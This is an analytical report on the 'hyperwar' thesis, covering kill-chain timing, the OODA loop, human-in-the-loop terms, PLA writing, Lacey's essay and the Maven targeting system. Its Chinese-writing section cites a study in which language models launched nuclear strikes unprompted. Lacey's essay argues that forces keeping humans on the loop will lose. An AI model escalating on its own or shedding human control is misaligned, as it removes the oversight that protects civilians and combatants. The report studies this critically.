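# The hyperwar thesis: will combat become too fast for human decisions?

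## How combat decisions are divided and timed

The hyperwar thesis is that artificial intelligence (AI) will make combat too fast for human decisions. The name comes from John Allen and Amir Husain, who used "hyperwar" in 2017 for conflict with almost no human decisions in the cycle of sensing, deciding and striking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how armed forces have already begun to use AI to help choose whom to target and what force to use. Automatic defences against missiles and rockets already fire faster than people can decide, and the dispute is over how far this will spread through the rest of war. To follow that dispute, readers need to know that a combat decision is seldom one act by one person. Even a strike on a single vehicle involves several people, who settle different questions at different speeds.

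### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose a surveillance drone records a truck that might carry a ballistic missile. The truck is not in the day's plans. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine manual *Targeting* divides what follows into six steps, known together as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

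To find is to detect something that may be a target. Commanders influence this step before the drone takes off, by ranking the kinds of target they care about and choosing the areas to watch. To fix is to establish what the truck is, and where it is, precisely enough to shoot at it. This may require diverting sensors from other work. Sometimes the air component commander, who directs the air forces in a campaign, must make that decision, but often the staff of the air operations centre can. The staff also estimate how long the truck will remain exposed. Then they track it, keeping it in continuous view. If the sensors lose it under the trees, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

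The step that doctrine calls "target" contains most of the deliberation. Staff check the proposed strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate the harm to civilians, make sure the attack will not interfere with other operations, choose a suitable weapon and aircraft, and seek approval. According to the manual, this can be the longest step. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, may delegate the authority to engage to the air component commander, who may delegate it again to the chief of combat operations. For certain sensitive targets, the authority lies above the joint force commander. The manual's general rule is to give engagement authority to the headquarters that has the best information and can speak directly to the crew.

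In the engage step, the staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to attack. The crew must receive and understand the order before they release the weapon. In the assess step, sensors observe the spot again, and analysts judge whether the attack had its intended effect and whether to recommend another.

The U.S. Air Force calls this dynamic targeting, and staff may have only minutes to complete the whole sequence. They save time by carrying out steps in parallel. An armed drone that finds its own target saves more, because it can find the target and fix its position almost at once and may not need lengthy coordination. According to the Air Force manual, having less time to coordinate raises the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, attacking the same target twice, and using a poorly suited weapon.

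Targets known well in advance, such as a bridge, are handled much more slowly. Planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing a tasking order that crews then carry out over 24 hours, so about five orders are being planned or carried out on any given day. According to the manual, the process takes this long because of time and distance, since aircraft and crews have to be ready and within reach. The US Department of Defense approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that leaves more room for AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

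### Boyd's decision cycle

The kill chain describes what one side does to a target, but leaves out the enemy's own decisions and actions. The best-known model that includes both sides is the OODA loop, developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in the Korean War. Each side observes the situation, orients (forms a picture of what is happening), decides and acts. Its action changes the situation, so it observes again, while the opponent does the same.

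Air combat over Korea is a simple example. The enemy's MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the F-86 and could hold a tighter turn, yet American pilots shot down about ten aircraft for each one they lost, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics*. The manual credits the F-86's hydraulic controls, which let the pilot switch from one manoeuvre to the next more quickly, and its bubble canopy, which gave a better view. American pilots therefore drew the MiGs into a series of manoeuvres and gained a little time at each switch, until they had a better position and the MiG pilots were reacting to a situation that had already changed.

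In a briefing called *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd drew the general lesson from such cases that a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle. According to the briefing chart, reproduced on Slightly East of New (2010), a website on Boyd's ideas, the purpose is to appear ambiguous and so confuse the other side. Much of the military enthusiasm for speed is based on this passage.

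Boyd at first described a simple cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, and most summaries present only this cycle and treat war as a race around it. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out that his 1995 sketch looks very different. Orientation is at the centre. It consists of cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information, together with the mental work of taking all this apart and recombining it. In the diagram printed with Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" lead from orientation back to observation and also straight to action. A trained pilot who recognises a threat can break away without a separate moment of decision, and the same training has taught the pilot where to look. The diagram also labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, since people act partly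 to find out whether their picture of the situation was right.

A side can therefore complete its decision cycle faster and still lose. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes an invented case in which side B has the inherently faster cycle, but side A can follow how B understands the situation while B cannot do the same to A. A then controls the course of events, although B may recover if A fails to press the advantage. In the example of the truck in the wood, quicker approval would only waste the missile sooner if the analysts had mistaken a decoy for a launcher.

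Whether machines can take over orientation therefore matters more than whether they can speed up the other steps. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machines cannot orient reliably, because observations mean little without context, and in war the context is ambiguous, changeable and partly created by the enemy. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, nevertheless expects AI to move into orientation by fusing data from many sources and recognising patterns in them, but worries that opaque models trained on past data will add new uncertainty. Flat claims from 2022 about what AI cannot do should now be read with some caution. Recognising a known type of vehicle is already a simple form of orientation, and Johnson's argument is stronger for harder tasks, such as working out why the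 enemy has parked that vehicle in plain sight.

Boyd's scheme is an analogy, not a tested theory. Johnson reports criticisms that it is too simple, hard to falsify and of little use outside air combat, as well as the reply that Boyd never meant it as a rigorous model.

### Speed, tempo and timing

Speed, in the narrow sense, is how quickly someone does one thing, such as approving a strike or driving to a river. Tempo is the rate at which a force can keep acting effectively, compared with its opponent. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* describes tempo as speed over time and states that only relative speed matters. In the Falklands in 1982, British troops moved slowly over difficult ground in severe weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs. The Argentines hardly moved once in position, so the British kept the initiative.

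A fast decision does not guarantee a high tempo. Suppose a tank battalion halts for four hours, spending one hour planning its next move and then three refuelling. Software that cuts the planning to one minute makes the decision sixty times faster but shortens the halt only to three hours and one minute. This raises the battalion's tempo by a third at most, and by less if travel time is included. If the staff already plans while the tanks refuel, the software does not shorten the halt. For the same reason, the U.S. Marine Corps counts refuelling, repairs and even meals as part of speed. It also says that no force can run at its peak for long, so good commanders choose when to go fast and when to recover.

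Sometimes it is better to wait before acting. Defenders who counterattack too early push the attackers back, when waiting would have let the attackers advance far enough to be cut off. General George Patton distinguished speed from haste: troops who attack without reconnaissance or supporting fire get into action early but finish late. Daniels (2021), *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, applies this idea to machines. A force that rushes through its own decision cycle may lose touch with what its adversary is doing, and would do better to act when its comparative advantage is greatest. The Marine Corps takes timing seriously, but Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* criticizes *Warfighting* for treating time only as frequency and neglecting how long a war lasts, when opportunities arise and in what order events occur.

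### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Military writers also sort decisions by their scope. The tactical level covers battles and engagements, including decisions such as whether to fire at the truck before it reaches the trees. The operational level covers campaigns, which link those engagements to the aims of the war. Commanders at this level decide when and where to fight and when to refuse battle. They might decide, for example, whether to use next week's flights to hunt missile trucks or to bomb the bridges that supply the enemy's front. At the strategic level, governments set the political aims and the limits on force. A government may have to decide whether to attack launchers on the territory of a neighbouring state that has not yet joined the war.

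The time for a decision therefore differs by level. The crew may have minutes, the tasking order takes three or four days to prepare, and ministers may argue about the neighbour for weeks. The U.S. Marine Corps acknowledges that the levels overlap in practice. In a nuclear war, choosing to use a weapon is essentially the same act as choosing the direction of the war, and in a peacekeeping mission a small unit's conduct can have direct strategic consequences.

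Daniels doubts that Boyd's cycle still applies from one level to the next. Each pilot in a duel runs one cycle, but an army contains many people whose cycles run at different speeds and depend on one another, so speeding up one step may just create a queue at the next. Evidence that a drone crew can strike faster is therefore weak evidence that a campaign will move faster.

### Where the human stands

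Debates about military AI also use the word "loop" in a sense that has little to do with Boyd. Here the loop is the process of selecting and attacking a target, and three terms describe a person's part in it. A human *in the loop* approves each engagement, so software may select a target but cannot fire until an officer agrees. A human *on the loop* supervises, and the system selects targets and fires unless the officer stops it. When the human is *out of the loop*, no officer approves or watches the attack, although someone has still switched the system on and set the conditions under which it may fire. An officer who has only half a second to object is on the loop by definition, but for most practical purposes cannot stop the attack.

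American policy draws roughly the same distinctions in different words, dividing weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. The governing text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its original 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by a person. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase open to broad interpretation. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that "judgment" is the better word because talk of loops suggests a continuous oversight that ordinary weapons do not have either. The Congressional Research Service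 (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Even in Washington, people routinely use the American terms interchangeably, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Much of the military AI discussed later in this report is decision support, not a weapon in the directive's sense. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person, while an autonomous weapon carries out the attack itself. The retired American general Ross Coffman gave the reporter Jeff Schogol the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. The same sensor and software would be decision support if they displayed the detection on a screen and an officer had to press a button to fire.

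The current rules depend on whether a person presses the button. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this should matter less and that regulators should treat the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal deserves to be taken seriously because, by the time an officer is asked to approve a strike on the truck, software may already have sorted through thousands of other vehicles and left them off the screen. It is also somewhat urgent, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

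## What the hyperwar thesis claims and who holds it

### Earlier meanings of the word

The word "hyperwar" is older than the prediction that machines will take over combat decisions. In "On Hyperwar", published by the U.S. Naval Institute in July 2017, Allen and Husain write that during the Second World War the word implied fighting around the world, in many theatres at once.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the term acquired another meaning. *Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm* applies it to the American-led air campaign against Iraq, in which coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat sorties in the first 24 hours. Stealth aircraft and guided bombs allowed the coalition to attack leaders, communications, air defences and power stations almost simultaneously, and to keep attacking so that the Iraqis had no time to recover. People still chose the targets and planned the raids, but the campaign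 sometimes moved faster than the intelligence behind it. Crews reportedly bombed several targets that earlier raids had destroyed, and they regularly flew past sites that later proved central to Iraq's nuclear programme. *Hyperwar* also warns that governments in a crisis will feel pressure to attack first when surprise brings such large rewards. Both worries have since reappeared in the debate about AI.

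The idea that people will make fewer of the decisions in war appeared in print before anyone called it hyperwar. Adams (2001) put it forward in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's quarterly, *Parameters*, which reprinted it in 2011. Adams wrote the article about a decade before the advances in deep learning that impressed most later authors, so the worry does not depend on any particular kind of AI.

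### Allen and Husain's "On Hyperwar"

Allen and Husain applied the old word "hyperwar" to this idea. Allen is a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition, where Allen sat on the board. Both therefore had a commercial interest in persuading armed forces to buy AI. That doesn't make their predictions wrong, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

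In Allen and Husain's hyperwar, Boyd's cycle takes almost no time because people hardly take part in it. People would give broad instructions at the start. Machines would then plan the mission, carry it out and adapt to events, making thousands of separate decisions without further human input. Allen and Husain expect four effects.

Unlimited command capacity comes from the ease of copying software. Human commanders tire and can attend to only a few things at once. A program that can direct one unit could direct thousands if someone copied it onto enough cheap computers, so the article claims that the supply of tactical, operational and strategic decisions would be essentially infinite. "Infinite" is an exaggeration, since every copy needs a computer, electricity and fresh information. Copies also share the same faults, so every unit could make the same mistake at about the same time.

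Concurrency of action means using many sensors and weapons together where they matter. Suppose a defender spreads 3,000 drones evenly over ten sectors of a front, and an attacker has only 1,000. If the attacker gathers them all in one sector, it outnumbers the 300 defending drones there by more than three to one. If it can then disperse and do the same elsewhere before reinforcements arrive, it may defeat the larger force piece by piece. Commanders have always tried to do this, but Allen and Husain expect machines to find the weak point and coordinate the attack so quickly that the defender never catches up. Both sides' drones still have to fly between sectors, so the advantage depends on movement as well as decisions.

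Replacing soldiers with machines would simplify logistics, because soldiers need food, clothing and medical evacuation, while machines mainly need energy and ammunition. A larger share of the force could then fight. A single machine plausibly needs less support than a soldier, but the logistical burden of the whole force depends on how many drones and munitions it uses up.

The last promised effect is instant adaptation. A human pilot who specialises in attacking air defences needs long retraining to become an expert in air-to-air combat. An autonomous aircraft could change roles as soon as its ground crew loaded a different neural network, the trained program that controls the aircraft. Anything one aircraft learned could pass to all the others, and the "pilot" would survive the loss of its aircraft because copies would exist elsewhere.

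Two short stories about an American destroyer illustrate the argument. In the first, dated 2 January 2018, a cyberattack that nobody notices blinds the ship's sensors and locks its defensive weapons. A swarm of autonomous weapons then attacks in waves. The sailors have seconds or less for each decision and cannot keep up. Within minutes the ship is burning and flooding, and the wounded captain orders the crew to abandon it.

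The other story takes place on 28 May 2027, less than six months from now, aboard the fictional USS *Infinity*. An AI system defeats the cyberattack within microseconds, infers that a larger attack will follow and warns the rest of the fleet. Within ten seconds it has called the crew to battle stations. The captain hurries to the combat information centre, puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that the weapons are ready and starts the ship's "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of the hand. Autonomous aircraft launch from the ship and fight the incoming swarm. Some of the attackers get through and kill members of the crew, but the ship survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that nearly every step that required a human had put the ship in danger.

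In the text that gave hyperwar its modern meaning, a person still decides whether to fight, while machines choose the targets and how to engage them. The captain, whose superiors have already given him wide authority to engage because of the heightened threat, authorises the defence with a single decision. The weapons officer separately releases the close-in guns. Nobody approves each shot, so the captain is not in the loop in the usual sense.

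The two stories are weaker evidence for the value of speed than they seem. The ship of 2018 is lost partly because its crew is slow and partly because the enemy has disabled its sensors and weapons. The ship of 2027 has faster decisions, but also working sensors and a new kind of weapon, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from speed. Both stories also concern a ship under sudden attack, a situation in which navies have long accepted automatic defences. They offer little guidance about a battalion crossing a river or a month-long air campaign.

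Allen and Husain are less clear about these larger decisions. At the tactical level, they predict that the decision cycle will collapse to fractions of a second. At the operational level, they describe commanders who find and attack enemy formations much sooner because algorithms sift the intelligence and swarms strike throughout the depth of the enemy's forces. At the strategic level, the commander receives near-instant analysis. At these two higher levels a human still commands, and better information and tools may speed up that person's decisions without any need to delegate them. Their definition of hyperwar, however, leaves almost no room for human decisions.

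### The argument in five premises

Advocates of the thesis seldom set out their reasoning step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Machines can make combat decisions faster than people, and well enough to be useful.
2. The side that decides faster will usually win the engagement.
3. Some major power will therefore let machines decide, and its rivals will do the same.
4. Once they have done so, a force that waits for human review will suffer a fatal delay.
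5. The same pressure will spread from single engagements to the conduct of whole campaigns.

Machine speed is the easiest of these to accept. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, points to a 2020 contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI decisively beat human F-16 pilots at dogfighting. Husain acknowledges that people have questioned whether the rules were fair, but replies that AI wins in the end. He is probably right about dogfights. They suit machines because the opponent is known and the aim is clear, but in many combat decisions neither is true.

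Faster decisions win engagements most reliably when both sides can see and hit each other and the first accurate shot decides the outcome. They help less when one side has misread the situation, as with the decoy launcher. Proponents expect rivals to delegate decisions to machines because no government wants to be the slower side.

Whether human review is too slow depends on how long everything else takes. If a missile will strike in twenty seconds, a ten-second check uses half the time available. If an attack drone needs twenty minutes to reach its target, the same check adds less than 1 per cent to that time, and an officer can make it while the drone is in the air. Swarms are important to the thesis because large numbers of targets can create a delay even when no single decision is urgent. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 targets needs almost three hours, although ten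 officers sharing the work need only about seventeen minutes.

The step from tactics to campaigns is the hardest to justify, and Husain gives the most concrete account of how it might happen. Military planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces and estimate which would win. Husain imagines dividing the battlefield into a grid and having an AI make this comparison for every cell, over short periods. The AI would then look for the smallest movements of its own forces that would inflict the greatest losses, and it could improve by playing against itself millions of times. No human staff could follow thousands of changing comparisons, so a commander who wanted the benefit would have to let the machine act on them. The weak point is the figures that go into the grid, because sensors have to find the units in each cell and somebody has to judge how much an exhausted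 brigade is worth.

The hyperwar thesis has three versions. The weak version is that some engagements, such as defending a ship against missiles, are too fast for a person to approve every shot. Few people dispute this. The middle version is that machines will make most tactical decisions, including which vehicles to attack and how to manoeuvre, while people direct the campaign. The strong version is that machines will run campaigns too, deciding where to concentrate forces, when to withdraw and which front to leave without reinforcements.

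Evidence for the weak version does not establish the others. Allen and Husain's definition of hyperwar fits the strong version and their description of the future commander fits the middle one, but their two stories support only the weak one. Two works published by Marine Corps University address the more ambitious versions. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* connects hyperwar with the search for fast and reliable military options. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* goes further and considers whether general AI might displace human decision-makers, and even operators, from future battlefields.

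In 2021 Husain wrote that most of the scenarios in *Hyperwar: Conflict and Competition in the AI Century*, which he wrote with Allen, had already come true. His examples were the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq and China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. Both are good evidence that unmanned aircraft were spreading, but neither is an example of a battle too fast for human decisions. The attackers at Abqaiq could take their time planning because the target was fixed. Husain also cites the Turkish TB2 drones that devastated Armenian forces, but he says pilots controlled them from hundreds of miles away.

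### The "singularity" in Chinese military writing

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) introduced English-speaking readers to a similar idea four months after "On Hyperwar" appeared. It reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a battlefield "singularity", after which the human mind could no longer keep pace with decisions and combat. Kania's endnotes trace the idea to an article by Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing, published on a Chinese military website on 18 March 2016. That was sixteen months before Allen and Husain's article, so Chen cannot have taken the idea from it. Because the notes on the singularity all lead to Chen's one article, they are better evidence that the idea was circulating than that it was Chinese doctrine.

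Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives an English version of Chen's central passage in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen predicts that combat will become so fast that the brain can no longer handle the changing situation and must surrender "most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". According to Kania, Chen's human commanders still keep the final authority and supervise "on the loop", while machines do most of the fighting. People remain planners, administrators and commanders. Chen's view is close to the middle version of the thesis.

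Chen's article appeared within days of the match in which the AI program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania found that the match had impressed the PLA at the highest levels. Officers held seminars on it, and one commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Unlike commanders in war, however, both Go players can see the whole board and take turns. Chinese officers also studied Deep Green, an American research programme that tried to predict the results of different orders so that a commander could stay ahead of the enemy. The PLA's Joint Staff Department called for AI in operational command and planning, and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, head of the military's science and technology commission, predicted a profound military revolution.

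Kania thought some of this enthusiasm was perhaps irrational, but she also found caution. Two Chinese authors, Li Renbo and Huang Jin, called for "cool thinking" about AI, and Kania cites them for the view that it is not all-powerful and should meet actual military needs. Liu himself expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines. Kania also thought the PLA might struggle to collect and share the data on its own and its opponents' forces that military algorithms would need. Because the PLA lacks combat experience, it depends heavily on simulations and exercises.

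PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at the top, and information technology has made it easier for them to bypass several layers of command and direct small units themselves. Kania argues that this habit could make them either more or less willing to use autonomous systems. Generals who distrust their junior officers might welcome software that seems more obedient, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine. The PLA also answers to the Communist Party, which would resist any system that seemed to threaten its authority. Kania recalls that a Chinese company shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party. She expected no imminent move to full autonomy and doubted that the PLA had reached a consensus about removing humans from the loop.

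Most of the Chinese writers surveyed in CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* expect humans to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Many follow the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, and argue that machines lack human ingenuity and that the purpose of fighting is still to influence a human enemy, though a minority disagrees.

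*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is a more recent and more anxious discussion. It appeared on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, whose editors describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu both belong to China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. They are closer to military planning than most people who write about AGI.

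Rong and Hu accept much of the thesis's argument about speed. They expect AGI to react far faster than people and to give autonomous weapons and swarms an advantage in attack, so that striking first may become the best defence. But they do not expect it to help commanders see more clearly. Better predictions may make leaders overconfident, and opaque, unpredictable systems may leave them in an "artificial intelligence fog".

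Rong and Hu also see problems with giving either people or machines the authority to fire. If people keep it, the weapons will deter an enemy less, and if machines receive it, they will decide whether humans live or die. They mention a wargaming study in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral starting posture, and they ask whether people could control an intelligence greater than their own. Although they expect machines to be much faster than people, they conclude that AI must remain under human control.

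The article's English translator found no visible follow-up and says that Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *PLA Daily* checks that its articles agree with military and Party positions, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA may be testing in private.

### Scharre's slower version

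Scharre connects Chen's singularity with Allen and Husain's hyperwar, but describes a gradual change and considers it dangerous. He explains that a commander can direct only a few subordinates at a time, so armies usually put three to five units under each headquarters and arrange the headquarters in layers. At five units per headquarters, a force of 10,000 drones would need six layers. If each layer took five minutes to understand an order and pass it on, the order would take half an hour to reach the drones, whereas one AI system might coordinate all of them directly.

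Swarming would begin as a tactic for particular situations. If it worked on a large scale, thousands of units could spread across the battlefield and converge to attack, and an opponent who relied on human coordination might be unable to respond. Other militaries would then have to copy the method. People would set the swarm's goals and sometimes change them, but they would leave the details of the fighting to machines. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, Scharre compared the people in this role to a coach on the sidelines who can change the guidance but cannot intervene in each play.

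This account describes how the weak version of the thesis could lead to the strong one. Automatic defence of single ships would expand into machine combat along a whole front, and people might eventually lose control of how a war escalates or ends. Scharre does not think this outcome is certain. He told Rodriguez that armed forces can choose how to use automation, and that human control would probably be worth keeping even if AI reasoned better than people.

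Scharre also expects the change to come much later than other writers do. In the book, he judged a battlefield singularity unlikely in the near or even the middle term, and in 2025 he still spoke of it being several decades away. AI has improved so quickly that capable software may well arrive sooner. But armed forces would still have to build the swarms, connect them and reorganise themselves around them, and Scharre's longer timescale is more convincing for that work. He expects cyberwarfare to change fastest, since much of it already happens at machine speed and needs few physical supplies.

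### Lacey's claim that human control will mean defeat

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, defends a much stronger version of the thesis in *Humanity's Last Order*, published in Small Wars Journal on 24 August 2026. He predicts that in wars after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles. He also predicts that any armed force that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

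Lacey's example is a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets. If it loses 1,000 drones against the first target, software agents travelling with the swarm reassign some of the remaining 9,000. If the whole swarm is lost, a higher-level agent sends drones from elsewhere. Agents at the operational level might even abandon the fight in the Taiwan Strait for a better opportunity in another region. A general would normally make that decision, so this is the strong version of the thesis. Lacey also expects the system to rewrite itself as it learns, and to fight perhaps ten times better at the end of the first day than at the beginning.

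All of this depends on the arrival of AGI, which Lacey defines as AI that can perform every cognitive task at least as well as people and can improve itself without their help. He estimates that it will arrive by 2035 even if one doubles the most pessimistic forecast. Later in the essay he relaxes this condition, writing that military planners should hardly change their plans if AGI came decades late or never, because a system with general ability in warfare alone is inevitable and might arrive before Christmas.

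Relaxing the condition weakens the argument. Lacey would train such a system on recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations, but an enemy will try things that none of them contain. He concedes that even AGI may be brittle and fail in situations outside its training data.

That concession also bears on his claim about human supervision. An officer who watches a machine causes delay only by intervening. If the machine's judgment really is better than any person's in everything, intervening will usually do harm, and Lacey's conclusion follows almost directly from his definition of AGI. But if the machine's performance can collapse in unfamiliar conditions, a force that has given up the ability to intervene may be the quickest to lose.

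Even Lacey leaves some important decisions to people. He wants humans to choose whether to start a war, although defences would have to respond to an attack without waiting for a president. Staff officers would write the "commander's intent", a set of instructions that might run to tens of thousands of pages. It would have to include any moral limits on the machines. The essay's title refers to this document, the last order a commander would give.

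Lacey also doesn't expect the machines' battle to settle every war. The losing side may refuse to surrender, or both may run out of drones and missiles before either has won. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground, with help from AI but in more traditional ways. His prediction that forces that keep humans in control will be defeated therefore applies mainly to the opening battles between two powers with AGI.

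## How automation shortens the path from detection to strike

Lacey forecasts swarms for the 2030s, but American forces already use software at every step of the kill chain. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Claims like this are often accurate for the part of the sequence that somebody timed, but much less so for the whole sequence.

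### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The project originally aimed only to use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to search the video for things worth an analyst's attention. Google supplied the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested.

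Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Project Maven, wanted to go beyond filtering video and create a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and attack the target. He took the idea to Palantir, and it became the Maven Smart System. People usually call the system Maven, although Project Maven also covers other work, including the recognition algorithms.

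The early algorithms worked best in the conditions engineers had trained them for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American staff found that the algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks, and had technology companies retrain them overnight on new satellite images. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had more than 100,000 users by September, about twice as many as in January.

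### What the software does at each step

To find a truck that might carry a ballistic missile, Maven runs computer-vision models over drone and satellite images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. It marks friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Without software, most of the images would go unseen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its imagery. But the software was less accurate than people, at least in earlier versions. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Computer vision has improved since then, so these figures are mainly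 of historical interest.

Staff compare the image with radar, intercepted signals and other sources to identify and locate the truck. Before Maven, these sources were in separate systems, and analysts sometimes had to work from printouts. Maven puts them on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Cukor, the project's founder, roughly estimates that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If that is even nearly right, most of the delay in this step came from gathering data. Analysts still have to decide whether the truck is a launcher or a decoy, which more data does not always settle.

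Tracking has to continue through all the later steps. Software can keep a box around the truck in live video, but only while a drone stays overhead and the truck stays in view. Automation helps here mainly by shortening the other steps, so the truck has less time to disappear.

Maven has changed the "target" step most visibly. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack, and an officer can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. The ranking takes seconds. Judging whether there are people in a farmhouse beside a targeted truck, and whether hitting the truck is worth the risk to them, may take much longer. Approval may also have to wait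 for a senior officer who is busy.

Once someone approves the strike, the target can pass electronically to the weapon's control system. In one National Guard artillery brigade, according to the Department of Defense, AI filters the data for an intelligence analyst, operations staff check the result against the commander's objective, and the confirmed target goes into the Army's fire-control software, which generates the fire mission. Soldiers still have to load the gun, and the shell's flight time is unchanged.

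After a strike, Maven displays the surveillance feeds and stores the damage reports used to assess the result. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it can use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to review those reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Smoke, cloud or a drone running short of fuel can still delay the assessment for hours.

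Palantir brought in Anthropic's Claude, a language model, in late 2024. Staff use language models to ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns among thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. The models do not find objects such as trucks in the images. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

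According to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025), Army leaders thought language models could not yet reason about physical space or follow events in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan to act on. AI has improved quickly since then, so this judgement may already be out of date.

### What the exercises measured

Few timings for the separate steps are public, partly because Maven is in operational use. Most of the available figures come from exercises, and each covers a different part of the kill chain.

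At Project Convergence, a demonstration in the Arizona desert in September 2020, Army officials claimed to have cut the time between sensor and shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In one run, satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, where a program called Prometheus identified a target. Another program, FIRESTORM, compared the available weapons and recommended a long-range gun. Operators approved the choice, and the gun fired at the target from 40 kilometres away.

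According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the 20 seconds run from when a sensor collects the data to when the weapon receives its order to engage. That period excludes firing and the shell's flight but apparently includes human approval. Identifying the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, had earlier given a similar figure for a slightly longer part of the process, ending when the artillery opened fire. The headline of Breaking Defense's report on his remarks, *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, overstates them, since the shell still has to reach the target. Murray called the equipment "very immature technologies" and said people were recoding software every night to fix problems. Roque (2020), who watched the September demonstration for the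 defence publication Janes, saw multiple misfires. The 20 seconds are therefore best read as what the system could do when everything worked, on a prepared range with engineers at hand. The officials also said the time depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through.

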